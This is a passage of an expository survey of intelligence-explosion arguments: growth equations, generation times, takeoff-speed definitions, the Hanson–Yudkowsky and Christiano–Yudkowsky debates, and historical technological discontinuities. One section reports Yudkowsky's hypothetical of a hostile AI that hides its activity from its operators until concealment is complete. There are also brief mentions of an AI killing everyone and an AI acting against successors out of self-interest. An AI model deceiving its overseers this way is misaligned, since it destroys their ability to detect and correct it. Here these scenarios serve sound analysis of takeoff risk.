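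Thorstad backs this with figures from other fields. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Better anglers do not solve the problem, because the easy fish are still gone. He grants that falling research productivity may not matter much for a system a little beyond present knowledge, but even a mild decline would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

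He adds that one bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth does not speed up, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Materials, energy and the size of atoms also set limits. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

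The comparison with chess and Go depends heavily on the choice of scale. Players' ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad's figures show that a machine's hardware can improve enormously without an equally dramatic improvement in some everyday sense of ability, but they do not establish which scale measures the ability to design AI.

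Diminishing returns are also weaker evidence against an explosion than they seem. In the drug and chip industries, research effort grew only as fast as firms could hire people and raise money. If AI does the research, each improvement also adds to the effort. Suppose the next doubling of capability takes one and a half times as much work as the last, but the last one doubled the amount of work the AI researchers can do in a given time. The next doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, even though ideas have become harder to find. In a mathematical model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), ideas get harder to find, but an explosion still occurs if the returns to research are high enough. Hanson and Thorstad have therefore identified a real obstacle, but they have not shown that it would prevent an explosion.

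Thorstad replies that the burden of proof lies with those who claim that sustained, accelerating growth will leave machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs many excellent reasons. This is a fair reply to anyone who is confident of that much growth, but it is weaker against someone who gives it, say, a one-in-five chance.

Direct replies to Thorstad have mostly defended a weaker claim. In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They do not abandon the strong version, and they offer evidence from machine learning and a new model of when strong growth would occur. The abstract of a philosophy talk,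 *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concedes more. It calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable" but maintains that self-improvement could produce dangerous changes in a short time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed but considers it plausible that returns to software research are high enough for accelerating growth. Thorstad also discusses his doubts in an interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*.

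### Waiting for experiments and for other people

Even a very fast mind, More pointed out, would have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change much in the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of firms and other people, most of whom would work at their usual pace. He expected progress to accelerate and agreed that each step beyond human intelligence should make the next one easier, but he disputed that the steps would be immediate. He thought enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

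Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modeled the point about experiments in a simulation. An agent choosing ideas to test picks the most productive one with a probability that represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. Each test takes the same time regardless of the agent's intelligence. An agent with a probability of 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with a probability of 0.1, and in the simulations it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. When each test took a hundred times as long, as physical experiments might, even an agent that always picked the most productive idea needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4.

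The ceiling follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. His agents only choose from a list, so they cannot devise one experiment to replace fifty. The floor is harder to escape, since some experiments are necessary and cannot be rushed. Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where trial and error is quick. Much AI research is digital, so the delays probably matter less for building a superintelligence than for what it does afterwards in laboratories and factories. Some delay remains even in AI research, because training a large model is itself an experiment that occupies many computers for a long time.

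### If intelligence is not one thing

The argument so far treats intelligence as a single quantity that can increase without limit, which many people deny. In response, Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version assumes an ability G that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. It also assumes an ability H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be skill at programming, and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system with more of G than they have, both abilities should explode.

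This argument is logically valid, and it shows what we would need to find out. It is fairly plausible that better programmers can write programs that program better still. It is less clear that skill at programming brings skill at science, diplomacy or war, because abilities that go together in humans may not do so in machines. Chalmers's partial answer is that a brilliant programmer with no talent for diplomacy might still be able to build a system that excels at it.

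Other critics worried about how to define intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that any measure people devise would be human-centred and distort what it measured. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, equated levels of intelligence with classes of computing machine, and argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher class. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room above Einstein within it. Both replies succeed, but neither helps to show that G exists.

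### What could stop it

Even a sound argument of this kind shows only what intelligent systems would be able to do. Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for whatever might stop them from doing it. He divides these into situational defeaters, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, where somebody does not want the next system or prevents others from building it. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or materials, but he expects supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

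He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. People might lose their enthusiasm as the event came closer, or governments might ban the research. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, about a ban, they agreed that the United States would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would develop the technology first. An AI+ might also stop the process if it concluded that building a more intelligent successor was against its own interests. A single AI+ that greatly valued building successors might restart the process, but if it was not the first AI+, earlier ones might already be able to block it.

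### How long the steps take

In 2012, Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence without any AI. Chalmers answered that at three IQ points a decade people would gain 90 points in three hundred years, which is AI+ at best, and that his own claim had a time limit. The time limit makes the claim surprising, but it has the least support. The formal argument for the third premise in his 2010 paper omits the words "soon after", and he restores them by assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

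Without that assumption, the argument gives reason to think that superintelligence may follow human-level AI, but not that it will follow quickly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the gain in each generation and the time it takes as separate conditions. Forty-nine generations with a 10 percent gain each give a hundredfold increase, however long they take. That would take less than a year at one generation a week, and nearly five centuries at one a decade. If the first generation took a day and each later one took twice as long as the one before, the forty-ninth would be finished in about one and a half trillion years, and every premise about ability could still be true.

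## When does self-improvement run away, and when does it only speed progress up?

Any AI that helps to build its successor speeds progress up a little. Whether the process runs away depends on how much faster research goes after each gain in capability. Most mathematical models of this start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the AI's capability on some numerical scale, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate of improvement. The constant k sets the general pace, and the growth exponent, p, sets how strongly current capability affects further progress. When capability doubles, the rate of improvement also doubles if p is 1, rises by only 41 percent if p is 0.5, and nearly triples if p is 1.5.

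Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles in the first year. The rest depends on p:

| p | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Keeps growing, roughly as the square of time |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Doubles every year |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5.8 | 68 | Reaches infinity after 3.4 years |

When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling of capability takes a year. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before. When p is 1.5, each takes only about 71 percent as long as the one before, so the doublings take 1 year, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on, and capability becomes infinite after 3.4 years. That date is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If capability starts growing at a percentage rate that would double it in a year, and the rate then rises, the first doubling takes less than a year and capability becomes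 infinite after 2.9 years.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised to find that any exponent p above 1 makes capability become infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year, this happens after about 145 years when p is 1.01, but never when p is 0.99. The two cases look almost the same for a long time. In the first ten years, capability doubles 10.3 times when p is 1.01 and 9.7 times when p is 0.99.

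Economists have tended to avoid exponents above 1. Sandberg describes a paper on the growth of knowledge that required knowledge never to become infinite at a finite date and never to have been zero at a finite date in the past. The first requirement rules out exponents above 1 and the second rules out exponents below 1, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a simplified model does not have to hold for all time.

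### Where the exponent comes from

The equation leaves the value of p open. Recent papers derive it from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In Jones's theory, the growth of technology depends on the number of researchers, L, as well as on the technology they already have:

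dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number speeds research up by about 52 percent. The exponent β (beta), which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of the technology lowers its percentage growth rate by about 24 percent with the same number of researchers.

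With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth cannot even be exponential. Jones explained the exponential growth of the past by saying that better technology supported a larger population, which did more research.

AI changes the result because better software amounts to more researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the AI, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available for research and AI does all the work, the research workforce L equals C times A. Putting CA in place of L gives:

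dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the first equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning the added researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, p is 1.2, and if the first doubling takes one year, the solution reaches infinity after 7.7 years.

Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while other papers use r for the returns to research effort, the ratio λ/β. In the example, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. Both pass 1 at the same point, so you can use either to tell whether progress accelerates, but putting the ratio into the equation as the exponent gives a badly wrong speed.

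The ratio is popular because researchers can estimate it without knowing λ and β separately. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the first rate divided by the second equals λ/β. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than research effort, returns are high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, and full automation would make progress accelerate. But the historical value of λ reflects human research teams that grew gradually. Automation might multiply the workforce almost at once, which could make duplicated effort a much larger problem than before.

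Treating the workforce as C times A also assumes that more workers can make up for less talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Ord concedes that the derivation describes a "labour explosion" and does not model a real explosion of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the derivation's estimate would be too high if some steps in research need an insight that no number of mediocre workers would reach.

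### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Computer scientists put machines into equations like these long before economists did. Ray Solomonoff's model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) includes a budget. The speed explosion that Chalmers credited to him, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is a simplified version that leaves out the budget.

Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing halves every four years when people do all the research, and that it falls faster in proportion to the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. As the price falls, a steady budget adds more machines to the community each year. The community's growth rate is then roughly proportional to the square of its size, so p is 2. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community, the community's size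 becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

He did not take the infinity literally, and instead used the more modest figure of a community a hundred times as large after 11 years. He worried most about the assumption that the price would keep falling steadily, which had so far depended on radically new inventions such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

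In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the capacity might do much more than n times the research, because its parts can share everything, whereas two scientists can exchange only what they can put into words. In Jones's terms, this would put λ above 1, which economists rule out for people. Solomonoff offered no measurements to support the suggestion.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled progress while people and machines work side by side, assuming that computer speed rises exponentially with the world's total knowledge. If people alone add to that knowledge at a steady pace, the result is Moore's law. If computers add to it in proportion to their speed, knowledge and speed both reach infinity at a finite date. If people keep working at the same pace while computers gradually overtake them, computer speed follows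 Moore's law closely for a long time before turning upwards towards infinity, so the early part of the curve gives hardly any warning.

Moravec thought his assumption was too optimistic, because new inventions often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. He weakened it step by step and found that the singularity was surprisingly hard to eliminate. It remained even when total computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. When computing power grew in direct proportion to knowledge, the singularity disappeared and left ordinary exponential growth. He could not solve the equations for the cases in between, and he returned to them in 2003.

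### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

That territory contains a kind of growth that the equation with p leaves out. If capability follows a power law, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws, using the equation:

dA/dt = A log A

If capability starts at 2 and time is measured in years, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and a 17-digit number after four. This is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, but capability is still finite at every date.

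The time that capability, A, takes to rise by a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed of growth at that level. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the singularity. If the speed is A², the total is finite. If the speed is A log A, growth still accelerates, but the total is infinite. Squaring the logarithm makes the total finite again, which is the same borderline that Moravec found.

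An equation like A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each learns a little from the others, so that individual output grows with the logarithm of the total. Kurzweil made a similar argument in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, doubting that there would be a mathematical singularity because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Sandberg found a weakness in Kurzweil's double-exponential model, which assumes that the resources for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate. If greater knowledge also increased those resources, as one would expect, the model would produce a singularity after all.

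Ord admits that this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range of conditions, and that a little duplicated effort could push growth out of that range. If self-improvement were continuous, as the equations assume, this kind of growth would be a mathematical curiosity.

### Loops that run in steps

The equations so far assume that every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. But somebody has to design, train and test the better system before it can do any research. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume climbs in steps. Those steps are too short to notice, but in AI research one step can last months or years.

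Growth that reaches infinity when improvement is continuous stays finite when improvement comes in yearly steps. Take p = 2, with capability and k both starting at 1. The continuous equation gives Walsh's formula, 1/(1−t), which reaches infinity after one year. In yearly steps, the same equation raises capability each year by its own square. Capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five. This is very fast growth, but only finitely many steps fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no formula for the size of the steps can produce infinity.

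The steps must therefore get shorter. Ord uses the term generation time for the time one round of the loop takes, and he proves that growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without bound as the rounds go on.

Generation times that halve each time, such as 1 year, half a year, a quarter and so on, meet the first condition because they add up to 2 years. Times of 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink toward zero, but they don't meet the condition because their sum grows without limit.

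Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and each multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. Capability grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth round is slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability then becomes infinite after about 101 years. Whether a singularity occurs depends far more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each one achieves, and the retold version of Solomonoff's model reaches infinity because each round takes half as long as the one before.

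Doubling time, the figure people usually quote, is therefore a poor guide to whether a singularity will occur. If every round of self-improvement takes a month and the gains per round keep growing, the doubling time falls towards zero, but capability remains finite at any given time.

### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Some improvement loops are slow. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and improving the first stage of training for a large model takes months. Other loops, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, take seconds. But the quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

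If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, an explosion would go through several phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. This assumes that each round improves capability by about the same percentage, which Ord finds plausible but does not try to prove. The second exponential could still be very steep, for example if each round took a week and improved capability by 10 percent.

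An intelligence explosion may also stop at a lower level than people tend to assume. Writers sometimes treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational, as if only the limits of intelligence itself could stop it from improving. Ord lists several limits that it might reach first. Even the best possible neural network might use its hardware poorly, and the training data might lack information about whole fields. Two explosions that started from different systems could therefore end at different levels of intelligence.

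*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit on speed with a different model. Its reproduction number, which works like k in Fermi's reactor, compares the research productivity that a small gain in capability adds with the productivity lost because further progress has become harder. If λ and β are constant, the number is λ/β. More money or computing power can make the gains multiply faster, but only up to a point. If the number is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, a small gain can at most double every six months, unless somebody shortens the cycle.

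Burtsev's simulations show that self-improvement can speed up progress substantially without running away. With no feedback from AI to research, his simulated world reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With weak feedback, which never takes the reproduction number above 1, they arrive after about 21 and 74 years, so superintelligence comes 22 years sooner. With the strongest feedback he tried, they arrive after 4.5 and just under 5 years. In that last case, the reproduction number falls below 1 again as capability nears the limit of existing research methods, though a major discovery could raise the limit and start another burst. He chose most of these settings to illustrate the possibilities, so the dates are not forecasts.

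### Several loops at once

AI research contains several feedback loops that feed into one another. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more software, and the profits pay for more of both. Loops that would each die away alone can keep growing together. Suppose each improvement in software leads to 0.7 of a further improvement in software and 0.4 of one in chips, and each improvement in chips leads to 0.7 of a further improvement in chips and 0.4 of one in software. The gains would fade if each field built only on its own improvements, but they grow when the fields build on each other's, because each improvement then leads to 1.1 more.

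Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a full economic model of this kind. In the model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these two feedbacks together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation that they fitted to trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years when AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the research in other sectors. Tasks that AI cannot yet do slow the process but do not prevent it if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

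The 5 percent stands out most because it is so small. The six years deserve less weight, because Ord argues that a singularity requires rounds of improvement whose length shrinks towards zero, and it is hard to believe that chip factories could speed up that much.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop alone would keep progress accelerating: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. The two hardware loops have higher odds but are also slower, so the most likely kind of acceleration may take the longest to be felt.

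The same arithmetic applies to companies. Burtsev shows that an industry can pass the threshold even when no single laboratory has, because each one picks up improvements from the others. In one of his illustrative cases, openly competing developers move from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories that put in a quarter more effort. A regulator who checked each company separately could therefore miss a runaway across the industry.

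### Infinities that do no harm

All these results depend on what A measures. A logarithmic scale, like the one used for chess ratings, turns exponential growth into a straight line, so whether growth is "faster than exponential" can depend on the choice of scale. A singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because if a number goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too.

Even so, some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Engineers often rate a system by the average time between its failures. If a system goes from failing on one task in ten to one in a thousand, this figure becomes a hundred times as high. If it then stops failing altogether, the figure becomes infinite, though the share of correct answers has only risen from 99.9 to 100 percent. Ord says the same of the time horizon, a popular measure from the testing organisation METR that rates AI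 systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks in the test. The system might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might do much harder tasks with less computing power.

Physicists have faced this problem with black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole had singularities at both its centre and its event horizon, and they took decades to show that the one at the horizon came only from the choice of coordinates.

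Computing efficiency is a less obvious case but a more important one, because it is what the economic models measure. An AI with unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but it might still do badly in fields where nobody has a clean way to check an answer, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers. Even a complete efficiency explosion could therefore produce a system that is not better than people at everything.

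### Reading the early signs

A growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity, although in the power-law model it always leads to one. Suppose a company finds that its AI's capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would never become infinite.

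Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, because the outcome depends on the entire future course of the curve, and faster growth in one stretch can offset slower growth in another. He still counts increasing returns as some evidence for an explosion and decreasing returns as some evidence against one. Near the borderline, even this evidence is hard to obtain, since measurements of AI capability are rough and a tiny difference in the exponent decides the outcome. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, which most discussions of AI progress ignore.

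Speed alone is also a poor sign of runaway self-improvement. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory with enough money and staff can make rapid progress while its feedback stays well below the threshold, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may be too slow to notice. He would instead measure how much each improvement in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research.

Whether AI leads to a singularity is a poor test of how dangerous it is. Ord points out that AI could do harm by making research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve. A company three months behind the leader would then be two and a half years behind at the old pace, and governments and safety researchers would have about five weeks to do what used to take them a year.

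## Would a takeoff be hard or soft?

"Hard" and "soft" originally described how long a takeoff lasts, as in Vinge's contrast between a few hundred hours and several decades. People now also use them, along with "fast" and "slow", to describe whether AI capability jumps far above its earlier trend and whether the gains stay in one project or spread through the economy. These three properties can combine in any way. For example, a takeoff might follow a smooth curve, involve a hundred companies and still be over in six months.

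Mixing up definitions of takeoff causes misunderstandings. Hanson has a reputation for expecting a slow takeoff, but according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he thinks AI could make the world economy double within months. He denies only that a single project would leave everyone else behind. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time than a sudden one. If progress is smooth, AI helps develop better AI from early on, whereas in a sudden takeoff it contributes little until near the end.

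### Measuring the speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between the first roughly human-level system and one far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. His measure depends on a clear starting date, but there may not be one, because AI will probably overtake people in some fields long before others.

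Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoided this problem in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* by looking at the economy instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, close to the recent rate, output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be startling.

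AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same ratio to the past and finds two apparent cases of a fast takeoff. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. There are no economic records from 10,000 BC, so this evidence is weak, but it suggests that a fast takeoff would be very rare, not unprecedented.

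Christiano's test does not really detect jumps. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to the human level, which, with some ordinary human growth, is just enough to double the total. The takeoff therefore counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the total falls well short of doubling in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grows exponentially at a steady rate in both cases.

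Yudkowsky raised a different objection when he responded to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected world output to grow by about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that regulation and habit keep new technology out of the economy long after it works, and that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is little use when approval takes months. If he is right, economic statistics would give no warning.

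### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The argument about whether one AI could race ahead of the rest of the world goes back to a series of blog posts from late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

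The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although the team had the right idea years before almost anyone else, it didn't take over anything. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that good tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks, and the more competitors learn about the leader's work, the more they copy it. Hanson thought this was why farming and industry had spread so widely instead of enriching a single tribe or firm.

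Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor could use its output in its own further work. Engelbart's tools made his staff somewhat more productive but did not let them redesign their brains.

An example in *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, shows how weak such a loop can be. Suppose Google makes its searches 10 percent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the company's next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everybody else does. Hanson's objection is strong before crossover, but beyond it a project running millions of AI researchers might produce the thousands of small insights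 by itself. The project has to reach that point while the rest of the world, with far more people and money, is improving too, and Bostrom's chapter does little to explain how it would.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can jump is human evolution. He roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. It favoured ancestors who could chip hand axes and outwit their neighbours, and the resulting brain could also build nuclear power stations. He infers that a small change to a mind's design can bring ability in many fields at once, and that AI developers may stumble on such a change too.

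A leap of this kind would not require recursive self-improvement. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human developers may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement begins.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a quality that is not being selected for can change abruptly when it appears as a side effect. AI companies work on usefulness directly, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and said the result shows that such designs exist, whatever evolution was selecting for.

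*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* offers another reason to distrust the comparison. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could teach their children in detail, knowledge accumulated across generations, and that alone could explain much of the sudden success of a brain only slightly different from its predecessors. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so they should not expect the same sudden gain.

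These replies weaken the analogy but do not refute it. Small changes in design evidently can have very large effects. It is less clear how quickly those effects would appear, because the change from ape to engineer took millions of years. Yudkowsky treats 10,000 years of human history as a very short time on the evolutionary scale and compares it to about a month of AI development, but nobody has a reliable way to convert between the two timescales.

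### The slightly worse version

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff because, before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that should have almost as large an effect on the world. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it. He argues that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will likewise exist before one that is great at it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

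Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first but denies that it has nearly the same effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency the year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was certainly one that almost did. A threshold can lie in the circumstances as well as in the machine. A hostile AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing, because they would catch it. If it can hide everything, it has good reason to act, so a change of a few percent in its ability changes its behaviour completely.

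Yudkowsky is right that thresholds exist, and Christiano's argument needs more than the obvious point that weaker versions come first. But crossing a threshold need not cause a sudden jump. Yudkowsky stresses the difference between a reactor in which each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones and a reactor in which it leads to 1.001, but that difference becomes large only after many rounds. After a hundred rounds, the first reaction has shrunk by about 10 percent and the second has grown by about 10 percent. A hundred rounds can take a fraction of a second in a reactor, but would take nearly two years in AI development at one round a week. A takeoff would be sudden only if the rounds were very short or the feedback went well past the threshold before anybody reacted.

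### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for sudden leaps in the history of other technologies. The researchers chose cases that seemed likely to contain one, collected data on some measure of progress, and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record had arrived. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention five years later takes it to 800, that is a hundred years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers classed discontinuities of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least a hundred as large.

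Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 contained at least one substantial discontinuity and 15 at least one large one. They found 88 substantial discontinuities in total, 39 of them large. Many of these occurred in trends so irregular that it was hard to tell what to expect next, and only ten events produced a large break from a clear trend. Even these figures overstate how common discontinuities are, because the researchers went looking for them. Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a substantial discontinuity. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition in 2012, though the researchers had only two earlier years for comparison.

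The ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) range from an Egyptian pyramid to a German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away. Several support Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the record roughly quadrupled. Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace also suggests that people watching the right trends could have predicted some of the jumps. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone following the range of rockets could have foreseen a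 leap in the speed of intercontinental weapons.

The size of a jump depends on the trend used to measure it. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships had been following a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Similarly, an AI capability that looks like a jump above an exponential trend may lie on a smooth curve that grows faster than exponentially.

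The type of measure also mattered a lot. Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, 13 contained a substantial discontinuity. Of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, two contained one, and neither contained a large one. An engineer can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others, as the makers of the Paris gun sacrificed accuracy and shell size.

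### One test against many

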